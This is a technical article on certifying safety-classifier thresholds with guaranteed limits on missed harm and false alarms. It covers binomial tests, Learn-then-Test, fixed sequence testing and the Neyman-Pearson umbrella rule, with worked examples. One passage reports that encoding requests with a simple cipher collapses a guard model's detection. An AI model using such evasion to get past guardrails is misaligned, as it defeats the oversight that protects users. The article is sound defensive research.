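# Setting a safety classifier's threshold with guaranteed limits on misses and false alarms

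## The two error rates and what a calibration sample can show

A safety classifier reads a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, and returns a score that should be higher the more likely the text is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots place these classifiers (also known as guard models or guardrails) before or after the chatbot to block dangerous exchanges or send doubtful ones to a human reviewer. The operator picks a threshold and flags every text that scores at or above it. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes both commercial moderation services and small purpose-trained classifiers in roughly these terms.

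The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier does not flag. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Each rate is calculated within its own group, so a miss rate of 5% means that 5 of every 100 harmful inputs go unflagged, however many harmless inputs there are.

At a higher threshold, the classifier flags a subset of what it flags at a lower one, so raising the threshold can only increase misses and reduce false alarms. Plotting the two rates against each other at every threshold gives the classifier's trade-off curve, called the ROC curve.

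### A running example

Suppose that the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of harmful inputs follow one with mean 3 and the same spread. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At threshold t the two rates are then

miss rate = Φ(t − 3), false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t).

No threshold on this curve brings both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate down to 5%. Setting t = 1.355 gives 5% misses but 8.8% false alarms, while t = 1.645 gives 8.8% misses and 5% false alarms. At t = 1.5, both rates are 6.7%.

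Real scores are less tidy than the invented classifier's. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which compares guard models for text and images, shows a verdict score so polarized that an operator has no room to tune the threshold at a strict false-alarm rate. The invented classifier is useful because its true rates are known and can be compared with the estimates from a sample.

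Kumar and colleagues, who work for a guardrail vendor, propose as a general hypothesis that any reduction in missed harm must reduce usefulness or convenience. This is true by construction when the score is fixed and only the threshold changes. Whether it holds between classifiers is an empirical question, because a better classifier has a better curve. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on a set of jailbreak defences, found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry questions at the same robustness to attack. Once the operator has settled on a classifier, the remaining choice is the threshold.

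### Why rare harm makes false alarms expensive

Both rates ignore how common harm is, but the operator's workload depends on it heavily. Let π be the share of inputs that are harmful. Then

share of flags that are correct = π(1 − miss rate) / [π(1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate].

Take a million requests of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, i.e. 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless. With the threshold at 1.355 the classifier catches 950 of the harmful requests and misses 50. It also flags 8.8% of the harmless ones, which comes to about 87,600. Only 1.1% of all flags are correct, or one in 93. The other thresholds on the same curve look like this:

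| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests missed per million | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.355 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 50 | 87,600 | 1.1% |
| 1.500 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 67 | 66,700 | 1.4% |
| 1.645 | 8.8% | 5.0% | 88 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 2.326 | 25.0% | 1.0% | 250 | 9,990 | 7.0% |
| 3.090 | 53.6% | 0.1% | 536 | 999 | 31.7% |

Even at the strictest threshold in the table, two in three flags are wrong, and the classifier misses more than half of the harm. Every kind of mass screening has the same problem. For air travel, *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) estimated from a survey of passengers that a false-alarm rate of 12.7% would be justifiable, and that this rate would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU.

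Whether 87,600 false alarms is too many depends on what a flag leads to (a refusal, or a second and slower check) and on how bad a miss is. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of content moderators on shared test items, combines both error rates in one formula: cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where λ is the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. Flagging nothing gives a cost of π × λ, so in the running example a threshold of 1.355 beats having no classifier only if a miss is at least 92 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss seems easily that bad when the content is help with a weapon, but probably not when it is mild rudeness. Hu also finds that when 5% of inputs or fewer are harmful, the compared model with the lowest cost can be one that misses 54% of harmful items, unless misses are heavily penalized. An operator who can't justify a value for λ may therefore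 prefer to set a separate limit on each rate.

### What current guard models achieve

Published error rates are mostly well above 5%. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe, and on 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning trace and final response from four reasoning models. Hu used about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless, and ran both dedicated guards and general-purpose language models on them. (For the guards Hu left out one benchmark, on everyday morality, as outside their purpose.)

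| Model | Test set | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | TRACE, prompts | 9.58% | 9.11% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | TRACE, final responses | 10.60% | 14.76% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | TRACE, reasoning traces | 13.65% | 15.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Safety-Flag, six benchmarks | 34.5% | below 32.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Safety-Flag, six benchmarks | 50.2% | below 32.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B (general-purpose) | Safety-Flag, seven benchmarks | 7.5% | 27.2% |
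| Llama-3.1-8B (general-purpose) | Safety-Flag, seven benchmarks | 7.7% | 84.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B (general-purpose) | Safety-Flag, seven benchmarks | 54.1% | 9.8% |

The 32.9% is the mean for the general-purpose models; Hu reports that all four dedicated guards stayed below it.

The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are, as well as on its two error rates. On TRACE, 92% of PolyGuard-8B's flags on prompts are correct. With the same error rates on traffic where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, it would catch 904 harmful requests per million and raise about 91,000 false alarms, so about 1% of its flags would be correct.

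The test set matters at least as much for the rates themselves. ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, while Wu and colleagues put it among the models whose false-alarm rate far exceeds their miss rate. The two evaluations use different inputs and may also differ in how they extract a verdict from the model, so it is hard to say which difference explains the reversal. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a standard exam set, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a harder one.

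A measured error rate is also uncertain because it always reflects disagreement with a particular set of labels, and those labels can be questionable. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard model, includes a manual check of some of the model's errors. A notable portion of the apparent false alarms were on prompts that one could reasonably call unsafe.

Rates on live traffic can be far lower than any in the table. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that their system at Anthropic flagged 0.05% of production traffic in December 2025, against 0.38% for an earlier version. These figures include both correct and mistaken flags, so where harm is rare, they are approximate upper limits on the false-alarm rate. They give no information about the miss rate, which nobody can compute without knowing which unflagged requests were harmful.

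### From an observed rate to a certified one

To estimate both rates, the operator needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the developer kept out of training. In the running example, it holds 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs. Suppose the classifier misses 50 of the harmful ones at some threshold. The observed miss rate is 5%, but the true miss rate, over all the harmful inputs the classifier will ever receive, may be higher or lower. A classifier with a true miss rate of 6% would miss 50 or fewer in about one calibration set out of ten. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the observed rate would fall between about 3.7% and 6.3% in 95 sets out of 100.

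If the operator's miss limit, α, is 5%, the question is whether the data make it implausible that the true rate lies above that limit. So the operator takes as null hypothesis the bad case, "the miss rate exceeds α", and tries to reject it. With k misses among n harmful examples, the exact binomial p-value is

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

Here Bin(n, α) is the number of misses in n independent examples when each has probability α of being a miss, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. The value p is the probability of seeing the observed number of misses or fewer if the true miss rate were exactly the limit, α. This probability is smaller if the true rate is higher, so one calculation at α covers every case in which the limit is broken.

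The operator also chooses a failure probability, δ, before looking at the data. If p ≤ δ, the operator rejects the null hypothesis and the threshold counts as certified.

If the classifier misses none of n harmful examples, p = (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = δ = 5%, this first drops below 5% at n = 59 (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485), so the smallest sample that can pass is 59 harmful examples with no misses. With 100 harmful examples, the number in each benchmark in Safety-Flag, a threshold with one miss still passes (p = 3.7%), but one with two misses does not (p = 11.8%).

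Now the running example, with n = 1,000 and α = δ = 5%:

- 50 misses give p = 54%. An observed rate of 5% is no evidence at all that the true rate is below 5%.
- 39 misses give p = 6.0%, which narrowly fails.
- 38 misses give p = 4.4%, which passes.

The observed miss rate thus has to be 3.8% or lower before the operator can certify a limit of 5%. A failed test doesn't show that the threshold's true miss rate is above 5%. A threshold with a true miss rate of 4% passes in only about 41% of calibration sets, and one with a true rate of 3% passes in about 94%.

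*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses another valid p-value, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour that an image model overlooks. This generality makes the test more conservative. For the same 38 misses, the p-value is about 12%, so the operator would have to reject the threshold. Each harmful input here is either missed or caught, so the exact binomial p-value applies and is the better choice.

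A high-probability guarantee means that, over the random draw of the calibration set, the chance of certifying a threshold whose true error rate exceeds its limit is at most δ. A weaker guarantee limits only the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets. With δ = 0.05, the high-probability guarantee does not mean that a particular certified threshold has a 95% chance of meeting its limit. Calculating that chance would require a prior assumption about how well classifiers tend to perform.

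### The sampling assumption

All of this rests on one assumption, that the calibration examples and the inputs in deployment are independent draws from the same distribution. For the miss rate only the harmful inputs matter, and for the false-alarm rate only the harmless ones. A calibration set that is half harmful is therefore perfectly usable for traffic that is 0.1% harmful, provided that its harmful half resembles the harm that will actually arrive and its harmless half resembles ordinary use. (For the share of flags that are correct, the mix does matter, and the operator has to put in the real value of π.)

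There are good reasons to worry about the proviso. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set from financial, medical and legal prompts full of technical terms. They score classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harm caught and has a maximum of 100. OpenAI's moderation service scores 79.0 on OpenAI's own test prompts and 0.5 on theirs. Deliberate evasion is worse, because the attacker picks the inputs after the operator has picked the threshold. Wu and colleagues found that PolyGuard-8B's F1 score fell from 91 to below 5 on prompts in which the attacker had encoded the request, for instance with a simple cipher. A binomial test on ordinary prompts would not have revealed either drop.

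A lack of independence can be harder to notice. S-Eval, the collection from which Wu and colleagues took their unsafe prompts, contains ten attack variants of each base prompt. Variants of the same prompt are not independent examples, so if a calibration set contains many of them, the p-value overstates the evidence.

### What goes wrong when the operator tries many thresholds

The binomial test also requires the operator to fix the threshold before seeing the calibration data, but in practice people compute the observed rates at hundreds of thresholds and keep the one that looks best. Suppose the operator in the running example keeps the highest threshold with an observed miss rate of at most 5%. This search always stops at 50 misses out of 1,000, so the observed rate is 5% whichever calibration set is used. The true miss rate at the chosen threshold exceeds 5% in 54% of calibration sets.

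Replacing the observed rate with a p-value helps, but not always enough. Suppose 20 candidate settings each have a true miss rate just above the limit, and each is tested on its own sample. Each test wrongly passes at most 5% of the time. If they all err at that full rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An operator who deploys a setting that passes would then exceed the limit with 64% probability, rather than the 5% that δ suggests.

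The procedure must therefore control the family-wise error, which is the chance of certifying at least one threshold that actually breaks its limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if this chance is at most δ, the operator can then choose any of the certified thresholds, even using the same data to choose. Their method, Learn-then-Test, is based on this result.

How much protection the operator needs depends on how the candidates are related. Thresholds on a single score, all tested on the same harmful examples, need less because the number of misses never falls as the threshold rises, so a lucky sample makes them all look better together. Candidates that differ in other ways, such as several classifiers with a threshold each, have no such order, and the figure of 64% is closer to the truth for them.

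### Three promises an operator may want

"Guaranteed error rates" can mean at least three things, and they differ in what the operator has to fix in advance.

- Bound the misses and minimise false alarms. The operator sets α, certifies as many thresholds as the data allow, and deploys the highest. The false-alarm rate comes out wherever the classifier's trade-off curve puts it, with no guarantee attached.
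- Bound the misses and also report a bound on false alarms. The operator again sets only α, but derives from the harmless calibration examples a ceiling that the true false-alarm rate exceeds with only a small probability. The data determine that ceiling, and it may be disappointingly high. There are now two statements that can fail: if each has a failure probability of 5%, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%.
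- Bound both rates at limits set beforehand. The operator fixes α for misses and a second limit, β, for false alarms, and accepts only a threshold that passes both tests.

Of these demands, only the demand for two limits at once can be impossible to meet because of the classifier's curve. In the running example, no threshold meets both limits when α = β = 5%, because a threshold that misses 5% of harmful inputs flags 8.8% of harmless ones. More calibration data won't change this. A valid procedure should then nearly always return no threshold, and the operator has to relax a limit or find a better classifier.

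## Bounding the miss rate and then minimising false alarms with one threshold

An operator who limits only the miss rate can always meet the limit, because a low enough threshold flags everything and so misses nothing. The task is to find the highest threshold at which the calibration data still support the claim that the miss rate is within the limit.

### Learn-then-Test step by step

Learn-then-Test, a procedure by Angelopoulos and colleagues, leaves the trained classifier unchanged and uses the calibration data only to choose its settings. With a single threshold and a miss limit, the procedure has five steps.

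1. Before looking at the calibration scores, the operator fixes α, δ and a grid of candidate thresholds, t₁ < t₂ < … < t_N.
2. For each candidate tⱼ, the operator states the null hypothesis Hⱼ: "the miss rate at tⱼ exceeds α".
3. The operator counts the misses Kⱼ among the n harmful examples at each candidate and computes the p-value pⱼ = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ Kⱼ).
4. A multiple-testing procedure that keeps the family-wise error at or below δ decides which null hypotheses to reject. The corresponding thresholds form the certified set.
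5. The operator deploys any threshold from the certified set, or none if the set is empty.

The main theorem of the paper is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the certified set has a true miss rate of at most α. (An empty set counts as a success, since it contains no threshold that breaks the limit.)

In step 5, the operator can compare false alarms on the calibration set and keep the certified threshold with the fewest. Choosing a setting on the same data that tested it is normally a mistake, but it is harmless here because the theorem covers the whole certified set at once. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, the certified set contains no bad threshold, so the operator cannot pick one, however much the choice depends on the data. The guarantee may fail for the remaining calibration sets, but δ already includes those cases.

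*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) builds an alarm for robots that are about to fail at a task. Among the thresholds that pass a joint test of both error rates, it chooses the one that gives early warning of the most failures in the calibration data. If no threshold passes, it returns none.

The grid of thresholds needs care because scores can fall within a narrow range. In one image experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, all of the detector's scores lay between 0.890 and 0.899. Only 9 of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1 would have fallen in that interval, so they rescaled the scores by hand. An operator can use training data to choose the rescaling, which leaves the calibration set untouched.

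### Exact binomial or Hoeffding–Bentkus

The p-value in step 3 is the exact binomial one. The more general p-value of Learn-then-Test, for any loss between 0 and 1, is called the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. If R is the average loss on the calibration set and lies below α, this p-value is the smaller of two bounds:

exp[−n × h(R, α)] and e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR⌉),

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), e is about 2.718, and ⌈nR⌉ is nR rounded up.

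For yes-or-no losses, the second bound is the exact p-value multiplied by e, so an operator who uses it loses power without gaining anything. In the running example, the exact test allows 38 misses in 1,000 and Hoeffding–Bentkus allows 35. A typical false-alarm rate is about 11.6% at 35 misses and 10.9% at 38. Angelopoulos and colleagues drop the factor e in an experiment where the loss is binary.

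Hoeffding–Bentkus is useful when a miss can be partial or when some misses count more than others. An operator might score each harmful conversation by the share of its harmful messages that went unflagged, or give a missed weapons request a loss of 1 and a missed insult a loss of 0.1. The exact binomial calculation doesn't apply to averages of such losses. The limit α is then a limit on the average loss rather than on the share of harmful inputs missed.

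### Fixed sequence testing

Step 4 still needs a procedure. A Bonferroni correction would work, but with 1,000 candidates it would test each threshold at a level of 0.005%, so a threshold would need far fewer misses to pass. Fixed sequence testing avoids the correction by testing the thresholds in order.

The operator tests the thresholds in increasing order, each at the full level δ, starting with the one that flags everything. The operator certifies each threshold that passes and stops at the first failure, without certifying the threshold that failed or any above it.

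Suppose the harmful calibration sample in the running example is typical, so that the observed misses equal the expected number after rounding. On a grid with steps of 0.1, the last part of the walk looks like this:

| Threshold | Misses in 1,000 | p-value | Result | True false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23 | 0.001% | certified | 15.9% |
| 1.1 | 29 | 0.07% | certified | 13.6% |
| 1.2 | 36 | 2.1% | certified | 11.5% |
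| 1.3 | 45 | 26% | stop | 9.7% |

Call a threshold bad if its true miss rate is above α. The procedure has at most a 5% chance of certifying any bad threshold, even though it runs many tests at the full 5% level. Let t_b be the first bad threshold in the order. We don't know where t_b is, but its position depends only on the classifier and the population of harmful inputs, not on the calibration sample. The procedure stops at the first failed test, so it can certify a bad threshold only if t_b passes. The chance of passing that test is P(p_b ≤ δ), which is at most δ because p_b is a valid p-value. If the grid contains no bad threshold, the procedure can't make this error.

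*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), a monograph on choosing a model's settings with guarantees, gives essentially this argument. The argument holds however the p-values depend on each other, which matters because they are all computed from the same harmful examples. It also doesn't require the miss rate to rise with the threshold. Any order is valid if the operator fixes it without looking at the calibration data, but a poor order may lead to a failed test before it reaches the useful thresholds. For this reason, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends the method for error rates that move in one direction, or nearly so. The miss rate of a single score moves in only one direction as the threshold rises.

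Angelopoulos and colleagues add that the family-wise error of the procedure equals the chance of passing the test at t_b. If t_b is just beyond the limit, this chance is close to δ, so the procedure uses almost all of the risk the operator accepted.

### The same threshold from sorted scores

On the coarse grid above, the operator ends at 1.2. With steps of 0.01, the operator would reach 1.23 on the same sample, with 38 misses and a false-alarm rate of 10.9% instead of 11.5%. The finer grid has ten times as many candidates, yet each test still runs at 5%. The extra candidates can't stop the walk early either, because the number of misses never falls as the threshold rises, so any threshold below one that passes also passes.

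The operator can therefore use the finest possible grid, and the procedure reduces to counting misses. The operator sorts the harmful calibration scores from lowest to highest, s₍₁₎ ≤ s₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎. If no two scores are equal, a threshold at s₍ₖ₊₁₎ misses k harmful examples. Let k* be the largest number of misses that passes, which is the largest k satisfying P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ. The highest threshold the operator can certify is then s₍ₖ*₊₁₎. For n = 1,000 and α = δ = 5%, k* is 38 and the threshold is the 39th-lowest harmful score.

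In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) arrived at this rule without a grid. Neyman–Pearson classification is the older name for the whole task of limiting the more serious error and then minimising the other. They call their rule the umbrella algorithm because it works with any method that produces a score.

Their proof is direct. Let q be the threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly α. The chosen threshold s₍ₖ*₊₁₎ breaks the limit only if it lies above q, and this happens only if at most k* of the n harmful scores fall below q. Each score falls below q with probability α, independently of the others, so the probability of a violation is P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k*), which is at most δ by the choice of k*. (The paper orders the scores the other way round, so the bound appears there as the sum from j = k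 to n of C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ. With 1,000 examples, its rank of 962 corresponds to 38 misses.)

The crowding problem disappears because the threshold is itself one of the calibration scores, but ties can still cause trouble. If a guard model gives the same lowest score to more than 38 of the 1,000 harmful examples, the rule returns that score as the threshold. The operator then flags everything, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the classifier useless.

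Tong and colleagues checked the rule on 1,000 simulated data sets with normally distributed scores. Picking the threshold whose observed error was just within 5% broke the limit in about half of them. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed error over five parts of the data, did no better. The umbrella thresholds stayed within the limit at the promised rate. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on real data, screening molecules for properties such as causing mutations or cancer. Existing neural networks could break the desired limit in 70–90% of the paper's repeated experiments, even when overall accuracy was high. The paper's own classifiers, which take the threshold from the umbrella rule, kept to the limit on four data sets. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had set the networks' thresholds to meet a limit,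 but many deployed classifiers also run at default thresholds.

### How many harmful examples a limit requires

The smallest usable sample is one that passes when it contains no misses, which requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For δ = 5% this is roughly 3/α.

| Miss limit α | Failure probability δ | Minimum number of harmful examples |
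|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 29 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 5% | 1% | 90 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

(Tong and colleagues swap the values 29 and 45, evidently by mistake.) A stricter miss limit requires many more additional examples than a smaller failure probability. Dividing δ by five adds 31 examples to the basic case of 59, while dividing α by five adds 240.

The minimum sample size rules out some real applications. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, mention a standard lung cancer data set with only 31 cases of mesothelioma, about half of the 59 that limits of 5% require, even before the analyst sets any aside for training. They remove the minimum by assuming that the data are normally distributed and computing the threshold from estimated means and variances. I would hesitate to recommend this for safety classifiers, because the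 miss rate depends on the lowest-scoring harmful inputs, and a sample too small for the binomial test gives little evidence of whether that tail is normal.

The 2016 paper also includes a forecast of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. The umbrella algorithm sets aside half of the 60 onsets for calibration, and 30 examples are too few to guarantee a miss limit of 5%, even at δ = 10%. The paper suggests a limit of 20%, which analysts could combine with a false-alarm rate of at most 40%. But the 20% comes from a chart of the trade-off computed from the same data. The chart's guarantee applies to each limit separately, so it doesn't cover a limit that an analyst chooses by searching the chart for an attractive one.

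### What the certificate costs in false alarms

Meeting the minimum gives a valid certificate but rarely a good classifier. With few examples, the operator has to set the threshold at or near the lowest harmful score. In the running example the costs for α = δ = 5% are as follows, where each rate is the median over possible calibration sets:

| Harmful examples | Misses allowed | True miss rate at the chosen threshold | False-alarm rate |
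|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.2% | 23.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7% | 19.2% |
| 300 | 8 | 2.9% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Unlimited | – | 5.0% | 8.8% |

With 1,000 examples, not knowing the true miss rate adds about 2 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. On a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, this means roughly 109,000 false alarms instead of 87,600. A typical certified threshold also misses fewer harmful requests, 39 rather than 50. The false-alarm rate varies with the random draw of the calibration set, and falls between about 8.9% and 13.3% in nine sets out of ten.

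Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples saves another 1.5 points. Whether this is worth the extra labelling depends on the cost of finding harmful examples, which may be very high for rare kinds of harm.

A miss limit of 1% is far more demanding for this classifier. Even a threshold with a true miss rate of exactly 1% flags 25% of harmless requests. With 1,000 harmful examples, the operator may allow only 4 misses, and the typical false-alarm rate is 34%. With 299 harmful examples, the minimum for this limit, it is 43%. Keeping α at 5% and reducing δ to 1% raises the false-alarm rate only from 10.9% to 11.8%.

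*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, describes a "pessimistic" threshold set at the lowest score of any known harmful instance, so that none of them is missed. This is the umbrella rule with k = 0. If the n known instances are a random sample of harmful inputs and were not used in training, then with probability 1 − δ the true miss rate is guaranteed to be at most 1 − δ^(1/n). For n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, that limit is 0.3%. In the running example, such a threshold would typically flag 58% of harmless requests.

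### Harmless examples in the harmful sample

Harmless texts mislabelled as harmful also raise the false-alarm rate. The classifier usually gives such a text a low score, and the test counts this correct verdict as a miss. If 2% of the examples labelled harmful in the running example are really harmless, they use up nearly half of the 38 permitted misses. The typical threshold then drops from about 1.23 to 0.99 and the false-alarm rate rises from 10.9% to 16%, while the true miss rate is only 2.2%.

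*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reports the same effect from earlier research, in which corrupted labels made the umbrella algorithm too conservative. An adjusted version exists for cases where the analyst knows how often labels are wrong. A safety team would probably find it more practical to have a second person check the lowest-scoring harmful examples. That check has to follow a rule fixed beforehand, because an annotator who sees that 45 examples count as misses will be tempted to relabel seven of them as harmless.

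Errors in the opposite direction are more dangerous. When annotators overlook subtle harm and label it harmless, those examples drop out of the harmful sample. If the classifier also scores those examples low, the miss rate measured on the sample will be too low, and the true miss rate may exceed α even though every calculation was correct.

### A ceiling on the false-alarm rate

The procedure so far gives no guarantee about the false-alarm rate. The operator can easily add one, because the umbrella rule chooses the threshold from the harmful scores alone. Once those scores have set the threshold, it is fixed with respect to the harmless sample, so the number of harmless examples flagged, F out of m, follows a binomial distribution with the true false-alarm rate as its probability. The operator has not searched over the harmless data, and therefore needs only one binomial bound and no correction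 for multiple testing.

The ceiling is the value b at which

P(Bin(m, b) ≤ F) = δ′,

where δ′ is the failure probability for this second statement. If the true rate were higher than b, a count as low as F would have a probability below δ′. In the running example, a typical threshold flags 109 of the 1,000 harmless examples, and with δ′ = 5% the ceiling is 12.7%. Tong and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds of this type for the less serious error, also from examples that had no role in setting the threshold.

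If each of the two statements has at most a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, because the ceiling's guarantee holds for any harmful sample. An operator who wants at most 5% overall can allow each statement a 2.5% chance of failing. The first test then allows 36 misses instead of 38, a typical false-alarm rate is 11.3%, and the ceiling rises to 13.4%.

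More harmless examples, which are usually plentiful, lower the upper bound on the false-alarm rate further. With 100,000 examples and an observed rate of 10.9%, the bound is 11.1%. Where harm is rare, the operator hardly needs labels to compute a bound. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of all traffic flagged is at least (1 − π) times the false-alarm rate. An upper bound on the flagged share, divided by 1 − π, is therefore also an upper bound on the false-alarm rate. When 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, dividing by 1 − π barely changes the bound.

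The false-alarm ceiling stops being valid if the operator moves the threshold in response to the harmless scores. Lowering the threshold within the certified set preserves the miss guarantee, but a valid false-alarm ceiling would then require either fresh harmless data or a bound that holds at all thresholds simultaneously. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides such a bound. Its usual two-sided form adds √(ln(2/δ′)/(2m)) to the observed rate, which is 4.3 percentage points for m = 1,000 and δ′ = 5%. The ceiling in the example would then be 15.2% instead of 12.7%.

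*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) applies this inequality with the roles reversed. In a possible deployment procedure for its detector, the operator sets the threshold from safe examples alone, which is useful when there are no labelled harmful ones. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% from 1,000 safe examples would then require a threshold that flags at most 0.7% of them, whereas the umbrella rule would allow 3.8%. The paper also notes that a limit on false alarms does not bound the miss rate. Safe examples contain no information about how harmful inputs score, however many the operator collects.

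### A fire and smoke alarm with a miss limit

Published safety classifiers rarely come with a miss limit and a figure for the resulting false alarms. Camera-based fire alarms are a close parallel, since a missed fire is much worse than a needless check. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two public detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on 4,306 test images. Each detector draws boxes around suspected fire or smoke and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. Sandireddy compared three rules for turning the boxes into one score per image: the highest confidence of any box, a combination of the three most confident boxes, and the highest confidence after discarding very small boxes.

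At a fixed threshold of 0.5 with the first rule, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. To meet a 5% miss-rate target, they needed median thresholds of 0.277 and 0.420 respectively. Copying a threshold from one model to another is therefore a bad idea, even when both were trained for the same task.

Sandireddy then divided the images at random into two halves 200 times, set the threshold on the fire and smoke images in one half, and measured both error rates on the other. The average false-alarm rates were:

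| Detector and scoring rule | Miss target 10% | Miss target 5% | Miss target 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, highest confidence | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n, three boxes combined | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n, small boxes discarded | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s, highest confidence | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s, three boxes combined | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv5s, small boxes discarded | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

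These detectors separate the two groups somewhat better than the invented classifier. A random fire or smoke image scores higher than a random harmless one at least 99.0% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the invented classifier. This helps explain why meeting a 5% miss-rate target produces so few false alarms here.

The guarantee in this study is weaker than the one described above because it limits the miss rate only on average over calibration sets. At the 5% target, the average miss rates were 4.8% or 4.9%, and Sandireddy notes that the rate on a single split can slightly exceed the target. A high-probability guarantee would require lower thresholds, which would raise the false-alarm rates somewhat above those in the table.

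The jump between the 5% and 1% targets comes from images in which the detector found nothing. In the worst misses that Sandireddy inspected, it had drawn no box, so the image scored 0.00. Some of these images showed a tiny fire on the horizon or a faint plume in haze. No threshold above zero can catch such an image, so as the miss limit falls towards the share of these images, the threshold must fall towards zero, where it flags everything. Discarding small boxes made the problem worse because it gave more of the hard images a score of zero. A safety classifier that gives very low scores to some cleverly worded harmful requests would have the same problem, and more calibration data would not solve it.

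The study also shows how an overall limit can hide a weak category. At the 5% target with the highest-confidence rule, both detectors caught more than 99% of the images with fire and smoke together, but fewer than 92% of those with smoke alone. Faint smoke is often the earliest sign of a fire, so these misses matter most in a warning system. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that their own method's guarantees also allow all the errors to fall in one group. A safety classifier with a certified miss rate of 5% over all harmful requests could still miss most requests of a rare but serious type. An operator who wants a limit for each type has to calibrate on each separately. If there are ten types, each with a 5% limit, and a total failure probability of 5% is split equally between them, the minimum rises from 59 to 104 harmful examples per type.

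## Bounding both error rates at the same threshold

An operator who sets both a miss limit α and a false-alarm limit β needs a threshold in the range from t_β, the lowest threshold that meets the false-alarm limit, to t_α, the highest that meets the miss limit. If t_β is above t_α, no threshold meets both limits.

A threshold that meets both limits exists only if the trade-off curve passes through the rectangle where the miss rate is at most α and the false-alarm rate is at most β. This can be checked by comparing the false-alarm rate at t_α with β. In the running example with α = 5%, t_α is 1.355 and the false-alarm rate there is 8.8%, so β has to be at least 8.8%.

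| False-alarm limit β | Lowest threshold that meets it | Thresholds that meet both limits (α = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | none |
| 10% | 1.282 | 1.28 to 1.36 |
| 15% | 1.036 | 1.04 to 1.36 |

For normal scores with unit spread and means a distance d apart, t_α = d − z_α and t_β = z_β, where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The limits are therefore compatible only if d ≥ z_α + z_β. Two limits of 5% require a distance of 3.29, so no threshold meets both for the invented classifier, whose distance is 3.

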